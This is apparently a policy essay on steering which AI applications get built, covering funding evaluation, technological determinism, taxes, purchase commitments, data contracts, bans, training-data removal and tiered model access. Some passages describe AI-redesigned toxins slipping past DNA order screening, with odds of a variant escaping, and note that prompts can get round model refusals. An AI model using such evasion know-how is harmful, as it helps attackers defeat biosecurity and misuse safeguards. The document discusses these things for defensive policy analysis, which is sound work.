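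Evidence that looks strong can turn out to be unreliable. *Artificial Intelligence, Scientific Discovery, and Product Innovation*, a widely reported 2024 paper by an MIT doctoral student, described a company that rolled out an AI tool to its materials scientists in random order and saw a large rise in discoveries. In May 2025 MIT said it had no confidence in the paper's data or findings.

The Department of Energy could properly compare funded and rejected projects at little cost. With more than 5,000 applications for 278 places, reviewers must have rejected many projects that were almost as good as the ones they chose. An evaluator could follow 100 projects just above the cutoff and 100 just below it for five years, a method the economist Sabrina Howell has used to study the department's grants to small companies. A lottery among proposals of nearly equal merit would be even better, because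 only chance would determine which ones were funded. Evaluators would also need to track whether the rejected teams found money elsewhere, because the grants changed little if most of those teams did the same work anyway.

### Is AI for science a safety measure?

Faster science can protect people. AlphaFold has helped researchers study parts of the malaria parasite that a vaccine could target, and the same methods could speed up work on a new epidemic disease. Science also has benefits unrelated to catastrophic risk, and these alone may justify the money.

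But a tool that designs useful proteins can also design harmful ones. In October 2025, Wittmann, Horvitz and colleagues at Microsoft and other organisations reported in *Science* that they had used AI tools to redesign 72 dangerous proteins, including toxins. Working only on computers, they generated more than 70,000 variants with different sequences that might still work. The software that DNA companies use to screen orders missed many of them. The researchers then worked with the software's makers on an update, which caught about 97% of the variants most likely to work.

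The remaining 3% matters less than it may seem. Someone who ordered DNA for 50 variants, each with an independent 3% chance of escaping, would have a 78% chance of getting at least one through. But the other orders would set off dozens of alarms, and most of the variants might not work anyway. The defence still depends on companies installing the update and investigating the alarms, and some DNA companies do not screen their orders at all.

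General progress in biology may also help attackers more than defenders. Moderna's COVID-19 vaccine would have arrived only days sooner if it had been designed instantly, whereas an attacker who could prepare in half the time might strike many months earlier. Practical obstacles may slow attackers too, but funders can't assume that faster biology reduces risk.

Developers can sometimes separate the two uses. The Arc Institute, a non-profit research organisation in California, trained its DNA model Evo 2 without the genomes of viruses that infect humans, other animals or plants. This makes the model less useful for designing viruses, but also for studying them. A skilled user can also train the published model further on the missing data. Open data has a similar problem. The Protein Data Bank was valuable partly because anyone could use it, but a public archive of what makes viruses spread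 more easily would be dangerous for the same reason.

The White House lists 18 challenges for the expanded Genesis mission. In one, which resembles the imaginary outbreak monitor, six agencies will use AI to combine clinical, genetic and environmental data to detect unusual biological threats early and trace their source. Another challenge is to design nuclear and conventional weapon parts faster. The administration regards this as deterrence, but other countries may respond by building more weapons. Many of the other challenges, such as space research or cheaper electricity, have little to do with catastrophic risk.

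The outbreak monitor would cost $25 million to develop, which is 0.5% of the $5 billion that agencies have committed. A government could easily pay for it without waiting for 1,000 health districts to subscribe. But the White House announced no budget for the biological threat challenge, and general funding for AI in biology would not guarantee that anyone builds a monitor. Lists of specific protective projects, such as IFP's *Launch Sequence*, give funders a more direct way to reduce risk.

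## Whether the choice of applications can be steered

Governments, charities and AI companies are spending money to get some AI applications built sooner, and are trying to delay a few others. Some technologists think this effort is mostly wasted, because physics and competition have already determined what people will build and in roughly what order. If they are right, a funder can change who builds an outbreak monitor but has little effect on when health districts get one.

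### The case that the path is fixed

Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025) argue in *The future of AI is already written* that people will develop roughly the same technologies in roughly the same order, whatever they choose now. They compare humanity to a stream flowing into a valley, where any barriers people put in its way only delay the water.

Part of the argument is that inventions depend on earlier ones. Nobody could make a telescope before someone had learned to grind lenses. Once the earlier inventions exist, the next one usually follows soon, and often several people make it at once. In 1886 Charles Martin Hall in the United States and Paul Héroult in France independently found the method still used to smelt aluminium. Hans von Ohain in Germany and Frank Whittle in Britain ran their first jet engines about a month apart in 1937. Lawyers for Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray filed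 papers for almost the same telephone on the same day in 1876, so people would have had telephones at about the same time even if Bell had given up.

Separate societies also arrive at similar solutions. When the Spanish reached Mexico in 1519, they found that the Aztecs also had irrigation, street grids, currency and tax officials, although the two civilisations had developed separately for more than 10,000 years. In AI, Barnett and colleagues estimate that enough computing power to train a model like GPT-4 first became available around 2020, and OpenAI trained GPT-4 two years later.

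Barnett and colleagues also argue that competition makes a technology hard to refuse when it has no close substitute. Countries could restrict nuclear power because coal and gas do the same job at a similar cost. Nuclear weapons had no substitute, so many countries built them despite international efforts to stop their spread. In the early 19th century Britain banned the export of industrial machinery, but smugglers took the designs abroad. They expect AI that replaces workers to be just as hard to refuse, because tools that help workers are not a close substitute. A cleaner with a better vacuum still has to be in the room, whereas a factory could make a thousand robots that clean a thousand rooms with nobody present. A company that declines to build such systems therefore leaves them to its competitors.

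All three work at Mechanize, which sells training environments to leading AI companies and is focusing on automating software engineering. Their essay ends by inviting software engineers to apply for jobs. An engineer with doubts about automating other people's work may find it easier to join after reading that it will happen anyway. The founders' commercial interest is a good reason to look for examples they left out, but it doesn't make the argument wrong, and they may have believed it before they started the company.

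### Inventions that came late or not at all

A list of simultaneous inventions can't show how often people failed to make or use something that was already possible. Drago's *Technocalvinism* gives several such cases. People in Mesoamerica put wheels on toys but not on carts, even though the Maya built a paved road more than 60 miles long. Some historians explain this by the lack of animals to pull carts, but Drago points out that people could have pushed wheelbarrows. In the second century BC, Greek craftsmen made a complex geared device for tracking the heavens, and nobody made anything comparable until at least the 14th century. The Romans made extremely durable concrete, but the recipe was then lost for almost two thousand years.

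Luke Drago has a commercial interest too, as a co-founder of Workshop Labs, which develops AI that works for an individual user instead of replacing workers.

Drago also complains that nobody could prove the theory wrong. If people leave a technology unused, the theory's defenders can say that it offered no decisive advantage, or that its time will come. Barnett and colleagues do something like this with human cloning. They accept that it looks like a counterexample, but argue that cloning would take decades to give a country any advantage and that one generation is too short a test. That may be true of cloning, but to make the theory testable, they would have to name the decisive technologies in advance and say when each should appear by. They name full automation but give no date for it.

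Solar power is a more useful example for anyone who wants to steer AI. Governments subsidised it when fossil fuels were far cheaper, manufacturers learned to make panels for less as they made more of them, and solar power became competitive. It was a poor substitute for fossil fuels until governments had paid for years of production. This answers a reply that Barnett and colleagues could make, that people were free to choose because energy always had substitutes. A country may therefore be able to make a dangerous technology easier to refuse by creating an alternative to it.

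Drago hopes to do the same with AI that helps workers, and thinks developers should hurry, because people who have already lost their jobs can't pay for tools that would have kept them competitive. There may also be few enough leading researchers for their choices to matter; Meta reportedly offered one more than $1 billion. But if others can do the same work a few months later, a researcher who refuses to do it delays it by only those months.

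Jan Kulveit, who studies how people could gradually lose power to AI, objects that the essay treats humanity's poor coordination as permanent. Some developers are building tools for forecasting and agreement, and a civilisation that used them well might be able to choose its technologies deliberately. This is a good answer to the claim that choice is impossible, but a weaker one for the next few years, because the tools would have to be ready, and governments would have to trust them, before the technologies they are meant to control arrive.

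### Whether, when, in what form and in whose hands

Safety often depends on when a technology arrives, what it can do and who can use it, but much of this dispute is about whether it will ever arrive. Once models became good at programming, someone was almost certain to build AI that finds software flaws. It still mattered whether online shops got a tool to repair those flaws three months before attacks began or three months after. It also mattered whether the tool could also write attacks, and whether criminals could use it from the first day.

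Barnett and colleagues concede that delaying or regulating a technology may be possible, and doubt only that people can forgo it entirely. They also say GPT-4 arrived two years after the computing power for it became available. Two years is negligible on the scale of Aztec and Spanish history, but it is more than enough time to install a defence that takes five months.

*Water Above the Ocean*, a reply by a self-described technological determinist, makes a similar point using the end of the British Empire. Britain was probably too small to rule distant colonies forever, so the United States, Canada, Australia and India were all going to become independent. Canada and Australia did so slowly and peacefully, but in India, independence displaced millions of people and hundreds of thousands died.

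The form of a technology may be easiest to influence early, because later developers build on what already exists. For example, Forethought suggests supporting AI agents that people assemble from language models and ordinary software, since these are easier to inspect than agents trained as a single system. But agents trained as a single system may work better, and promoting the alternative could mean competing with the budgets of the largest AI companies.

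Simultaneous invention is still a serious problem for anyone who tries to delay a technology alone. If von Ohain had abandoned the jet engine, Whittle would have run one a month later. A single AI company that stops work on a dangerous capability may likewise delay it very little, unless its rivals are far behind or stop too.

### How the market can cancel a speed-up

The counterfactual speed-up is how much earlier an application arrives because of an intervention. Forethought explains why this speed-up can be much smaller than one would expect from the money spent.

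Suppose a tool needs $30 million of work and companies already spend $10 million a year on it, so they will finish in three years. If a charity adds $5 million a year, the completion date depends on how the companies respond.

| What the companies do | Time to finish | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|
| Keep spending $10 million a year | 2 years | 12 months |
| Cut their spending by $3 million a year | 2.5 years | 6 months |
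| Cut it by $5 million a year immediately | 3 years | none |
| Cut it by $5 million a year after the first year | 2.5 years | 6 months |
| Add $5 million a year because the project looks promising | 1.5 years | 18 months |

If a charity plans to give a tool away, a company might spend less on developing its own because it expects to earn less from it. But Forethought notes that markets can take a year or two to adjust. The fourth row shows that when companies respond slowly, the charity's money still produces a useful speed-up, even if they eventually withdraw a dollar for every dollar it adds. A charity's money is least likely to displace other spending on tools with few paying customers, because the market-size effect leaves those tools short of research and companies have little spending to withdraw.

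Better AI can also cancel a speed-up, since a new model may make work on an older one unnecessary. Deep learning, for example, made earlier generations of translation software obsolete. Forethought therefore favours projects that will bring benefits soon, and work that should stay useful when models change, such as collecting good data. It also favours work that AI will be slow to automate, for instance because it involves biological experiments.

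Building an outbreak monitor even a few months sooner is valuable if an epidemic begins during those months. The funder can't know in advance whether one will, which is a reason to have several defences in progress.

### Fuel prices and clean cars

A government can make a technology less profitable by taxing it. The best evidence that this redirects invention comes from the car industry. *Carbon Taxes, Path Dependency, and Directed Technical Change* (Aghion, Dechezleprêtre and colleagues, 2016) followed 3,412 companies and individual inventors from 1986 to 2005. It counted patents for electric, hybrid and hydrogen vehicles as clean and those for combustion engines as dirty. It included only inventions patented in the United States, Europe and Japan, which are usually the valuable ones.

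If fuel prices rise everywhere at once, their effect is hard to separate from that of everything else that changed that year. But fuel taxes differ between countries, and companies depend on different markets. Aghion and colleagues therefore gave each company its own fuel price, an average of national prices weighted by where the company had filed patents before 1986. For a company with 20 patents in the United States and 10 in Germany, the US price would count for two-thirds and the German price for one-third, before an adjustment for the size of the two economies. They could then compare companies that faced different price changes in the same year.

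With P as the fuel price including tax, they estimated that

clean patents ∝ P^0.97 and dirty patents ∝ P^−0.57

A 10% higher fuel price was associated with about 10% more clean patents and about 6% fewer dirty ones. If the price were 40% higher, the ratio of clean to dirty patents would rise by about 68%.

Companies also tended to continue with whatever they had done before. A company with 10% more past clean inventions produced about 3% more new ones, and for dirty inventions the figure was over 5%. What other inventors were doing in the countries where a company's own inventors worked also influenced its choices. Because the industry knew so much more about combustion engines, Aghion and colleagues calculated that clean knowledge would not catch up until well after 2030 at 2005 fuel prices. A permanent 40% rise in fuel prices in 2006 would have brought that forward to 2020. Once clean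 research is under way, the same tendency helps it continue, which is a reason to act early.

Aghion and colleagues were surprised to find that government research subsidies for clean transport had no detectable effect. Emission regulations had no detectable effect either, but the study's measure of regulation covered pollutants that harm air quality, not carbon dioxide.

Rozendaal and Vollebergh (2021), in *Policy-Induced Innovation in Clean Technologies*, studied patents from 2000 to 2016 with a measure of regulation better suited to the question. They calculated how far the average manufacturer in each market still had to improve to meet the latest announced limit on carbon dioxide or fuel use. They counted only limits that were compulsory and stricter than current performance. These standards strongly increased clean patents, especially for electric and hydrogen vehicles. Fuel taxes also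 seemed to increase them, but pre-tax fuel prices did not. Unlike the earlier study, theirs found no sign that taxes or standards reduced dirty invention.

The studies disagree about prices, perhaps because they cover different years. Standards had become much stricter by the end of the later period, while fuel taxes, adjusted for inflation, had hardly changed. A company may also respond more to a tax or a deadline it expects to last than to an oil price that could fall next year. Both studies support the view that governments can change what companies invent.

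A tax on petrol cars helps electric cars because drivers can replace one with the other. But someone who wants a video generator will not buy an outbreak monitor instead. Taxes therefore suit pairs of AI applications that do the same job, such as an agent that can attack any network and a narrower tool that only repairs software. Paying for useful results makes more sense for an outbreak monitor than taxing something else.

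AI prices also fall much faster than fuel prices. At the rate Epoch AI reports, falling prices would take about seven weeks to offset a 40% tax on running a model at a fixed level of performance. The taxed application would still cost more than an untaxed rival, but the tax might no longer deter many customers.

An announced standard could work better. Suppose a government says in 2027 that from 2029 any company supplying software to hospitals must install fixes for serious flaws within seven days. The median across organisations today is 43 days, so many suppliers would need new tools. Developers would know two years ahead that those tools would have buyers. A limit of 40 days would create little demand for new tools, because suppliers could meet it by hiring a few more people.

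### Promising to buy a vaccine

In an advance market commitment, a funder promises to buy the result of research instead of paying for the research itself. The funder doesn't have to guess which laboratory will succeed, and pays nothing if nobody produces anything that meets the conditions.

Donors tested the idea in a pilot programme for a vaccine against pneumococcus, a bacterium that the World Health Organization estimated was killing more than 700,000 young children a year in developing countries. Kremer, Levin and Snyder (2020), in *Advance Market Commitments*, describe how it worked. In 2007 five governments and the Gates Foundation pledged $1.5 billion. Manufacturers then bid for ten-year contracts to supply poor countries at no more than $3.50 a dose. A company that promised X million doses a year received this share of the fund:

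X / 200

because planners expected a need for 200 million doses a year. GSK and Pfizer each promised 30 million in 2010, which entitled each to 15%, or $225 million. The fund paid the money as an extra $3.50 on each early dose, so it ran out after about 64 million doses, roughly a fifth of what each company had agreed to supply.

The promise addressed companies' fear that buyers would push down the price once a vaccine factory was built. A company can't easily use such a factory for anything else, so buyers can demand a price that covers little more than the running costs. A company that expects this builds a small factory or none. Tying the money to promised capacity also stopped a company from building a small factory and slowly collecting the whole fund.

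By 2016, 60 of the 73 eligible countries were using the vaccine. The programme had reached more than 150 million children by 2020 and saved an estimated 700,000 lives. But this doesn't prove that the promise caused the vaccine's success, and Kremer and colleagues say they have no valid comparison with a world without the promise. The closest comparison is the rotavirus vaccine, which the vaccine alliance Gavi also bought for poor countries at around the same time, but without such a promise. Coverage in those countries caught up with the global average almost five years sooner for the pneumococcal vaccine than for the rotavirus vaccine. If pneumococcal coverage had risen as slowly as rotavirus coverage, about 67 million fewer babies would have received the pneumococcal vaccine.

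Two vaccines can spread at different speeds for many reasons, so this is suggestive evidence at best. *Unjournal Evals*, a post about an independent review of the paper, describes its method as "spreadsheet empirics". All three economists also helped design the programme.

Médecins Sans Frontières (MSF), a medical charity that campaigns for cheaper medicines, is much more critical. According to MSF's *Analysis and Critique of the Advance Market Commitment* (2020), the programme did not speed up research, because a pneumococcal vaccine had been on sale since 2000 and rivals were already developing others. Pfizer and GSK received 82% of the money. The Serum Institute of India, the first manufacturer from a developing country to qualify, received 5%, and only in 2020. Demand also exceeded forecasts, and supply fell short by up to 29 million doses between 2012 and 2014, which delayed the vaccine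 in 23 countries.

Kremer and colleagues agree with the critics that the vaccine was close to ready and that at least one company would probably have taken part for less than $3.50. They defend the price because the harm from a failed deal would have far outweighed the possible saving. They calculate that $3.50 was a better offer than $2 if the lower price carried even a 4% risk that the companies would refuse. The programme is good evidence that a promise can speed up manufacturing and distribution, but not much evidence about whether it can speed up invention.

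Kremer, Levin and Snyder (2022), in *Designing Advance Market Commitments for New Vaccines*, found that the best terms for an advance market commitment depend heavily on how far along the product is. Politicians tend to favour products that are nearly finished, because the manufacturers can lobby for them and the politicians can hope to announce a success before leaving office. A promise to buy a product that may take 15 years to develop has neither advantage, though it may do more good.

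The same method could pay for the imaginary outbreak monitor. With 300 districts, the monitor would fall $17.6 million short of recovering its development cost over 78,000 reports. A funder could promise to add about $226 to the price of each report, and would owe nothing if no monitor worked. Defining "worked" would be the difficult part. A trial can measure how well a vaccine protects people, but a monitor that did well on past flu seasons might still miss a new disease. Any developer with a monitor almost ready would also press for a definition that favored its own product.

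### Police data and facial recognition

Governments also hold data that companies can't get elsewhere, and can provide access to it as part of a contract. In *Data-intensive Innovation and the State*, Beraja, Yang and Yuchtman (2023) studied Chinese facial recognition companies that worked for public security agencies. Agencies with many surveillance cameras could give a company far more video for training its software than agencies with few. The company could then build on the trained software in products for other customers.

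Beraja and colleagues compared companies whose government contracts came with a lot of data with companies whose contracts came with little. Comparing companies with and without contracts would have mixed up the effects of data, money and prestige. Suppose companies with data-rich contracts went from releasing four commercial programs a year to ten, while those with data-poor contracts went from four to seven. Both groups gained from having a government customer, but the data would account for the extra three programs. The study used a more elaborate version of this comparison, called triple differences, which removes further unrelated differences. It found that data-rich contracts led to substantially more commercial software.

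This is good evidence that a government can change which applications companies build, even without meaning to. The police wanted to identify people, and the companies also produced software for ordinary customers. A government could use the same effect for protection, for example by giving a developer secure access to clinic records along with a contract for an outbreak monitor. But the study covers one technology in one country, and the number of programs is a poor measure of how useful they were.

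Steering can also go wrong. In an earlier version of their paper, *Data-intensive innovation and the State*, Beraja, Yang and Yuchtman (2021) warn that a surveillance state's demand for AI may help the economy grow but distort innovation, draw resources away from other work and violate civil liberties. They think governments can justify sharing data when it has many other uses and citizens have few privacy concerns. Clinic records have many other uses, but they raise serious privacy concerns.

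The surveillance can also strengthen the government that pays for it. In *AI-tocracy*, Beraja, Kao and colleagues found that local unrest in China led to more government purchases of facial recognition AI, and that these purchases then helped to suppress unrest. Protests therefore brought the companies more work. Officials can use such contracts to steer AI towards keeping themselves in power rather than towards safety.

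### Banning an application

Since 2 December 2026 the European Union has banned "nudification" apps, which turn ordinary photographs of real people into fake nude images. The European Commission's *AI Act ban on nudification apps starts applying* (2026) announced the start of the ban, which also covers AI-generated images of child sexual abuse. Lawmakers added the ban to the EU's AI Act through an amendment that took effect in July, according to *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) in the National Law Review. The same amendment postponed the Act's duties for high-risk AI systems to December 2027 and August 2028. Agreeing to ban one application with obvious victims and few respectable defenders was evidently easier than imposing broad duties on many industries.

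A ban like this reduces the number of customers (N) more than the capability. It gives app stores, advertisers and payment companies a reason to drop the product, so casual users are less likely to come across it. A determined user can still run an open image model on a home computer or use a website outside the EU. The ban is still worth having, because each image it prevents spares a victim.

The ban has been in force for only a few days, so nobody can yet measure its effect. Researchers could compare visits to these sites from inside and outside the EU before and after 2 December. The ban came late, since DeepNude, an early and notorious app of this kind, appeared in 2019.

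Some American politicians want to ban superintelligent AI before it exists. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act in September 2026. According to Reason's *Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI* (2026), the bill would outlaw superintelligent AI and systems with listed "precursor" traits, and pause advanced AI development. Casar has also said that a narrower ban on recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds better AI, is a priority for the next Congress. Neither proposal has become law.

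These proposals target capabilities, which are harder to define than a product on sale. A law against self-improvement would have to cover internal work that AI companies never sell. It would also need a threshold, which is hard to set. Claude already leads about a quarter of the measured research tasks at Anthropic, and no obvious point on that scale separates a helpful assistant from a self-improving system. If lawmakers set the threshold too low, they would ban useful tools, as Reason warns in its headline, but if they set it too high, a company may cross it before an inspector notices.

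Sandberg found that restrictions work best on technologies that need large facilities and that few people want. The ban on nudification apps meets only the second condition, because the apps run on small computers, and the ban on superintelligence meets only the first, because demand for it is huge. An American law would also not bind Chinese companies. A national ban could still delay the technology if American companies are far enough ahead, and it could give other governments a reason to negotiate.

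### What developers can do themselves

An AI company can change its own models without waiting for a law. Moonshot, a Chinese company, removed material about cyberattacks from the training data for Kimi K3.1 Pro, which it released in October 2026. The Next Web's *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (2026) reports that this lowered the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5% to 81%, compared with 33% for its predecessor.

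The removal therefore cancelled only about a sixth of the improvement between the two models. This is probably because finding and exploiting a flaw depends mostly on understanding programs, which the model learned from ordinary code. To remove the rest, a company might have to make the model worse at the work its customers pay for. Removing data may work better for capabilities that depend on specialised facts, such as how to handle a particular virus.

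Moonshot published the model's weights on 4 November, so anyone with enough skill and computing power can now train it on the missing material. Removing the material therefore hinders amateurs more than a well-funded group. It still has an advantage over training a model to refuse, because a clever prompt can sometimes get round a refusal but can't draw out knowledge the model never had.

Moonshot does not appear to have lost its position through this restraint. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) reports that Kimi K3.1 Pro led the open-weight models on Artificial Analysis' Progress Index on 3 December. Rivals might therefore be willing to copy a small sacrifice like this one. A larger sacrifice that also harmed ordinary programming would be harder to sustain, because customers could switch to a competitor that had not made it.

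Anthropic has taken a different approach with its most capable models. *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) explains that Fable and Mythos are the same underlying model. Anyone can use Fable, which has strong safeguards against misuse in cybersecurity and biology. Organisations that work in cybersecurity or biomedical research can apply for access to Mythos.

This keeps the capability but limits who can use all of it. A security company can use the full capability to look for flaws, while most criminals have to get past the safeguards. This delays the attack (A) without delaying the repair tool (T). The drawback is that Anthropic has to decide whom to trust. A volunteer who maintains an important program alone may find it harder to qualify than a large company, and a dishonest employee of an approved organisation could misuse the access.

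Tiered access also depends on Anthropic keeping the weights secret and staying ahead of open models. An attacker who can't get Mythos can download Kimi K3.1 Pro instead, although it may be less capable. If open models match Mythos nine months after its release, defenders have the better tool for nine months. That is plenty of time to install an existing fix, but it may not be enough for open-source software, where maintainers had fixed only 12% of the flaws that Anthropic had reported by early November.

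A single developer can therefore gain time, but how much depends on its rivals. Anthropic could extend its head start by helping maintainers write fixes, and rivals could extend it by adopting similar access rules. If another company published the weights of an equally strong model, the head start would end at once.

### Comparing the levers

The evidence on prices, purchases and data comes from other industries or from one earlier use of AI, so the speeds in this table are rough guides for new applications.

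| Lever | Who can use it | How fast it works | What defeats it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taxes and rewards | Governments; charities can also pay rewards | New patents within a few years; about 15 years to change a whole industry in the car simulation | No substitute for the taxed product; rapidly falling AI prices |
| Announced standards | Governments | Before the deadline, if companies believe it | Targets that companies can meet with existing methods |
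| Promised purchases | Governments and charities | A few years for products that are nearly ready; possibly decades for distant ones | Vague conditions, lobbying and too little production |
| Data and contracts | Agencies that hold data companies can't get elsewhere | Probably a few years | Privacy objections; an agency that wants a harmful application |
| Bans on an application | Governments | Immediately for law-abiding sellers, though the law may take years to pass | Foreign websites and open models |
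| Bans on a capability | Governments, ideally acting together | Unknown, since the US proposals have not become law | Secret work, unclear definitions and developers abroad |
| Removing training data | AI developers | With the next model, usually within months | Further training, and skills the model can learn from other data |
| Tiered access | AI developers that keep their weights secret | On the day of release | Theft, dishonest users and equally strong open models |
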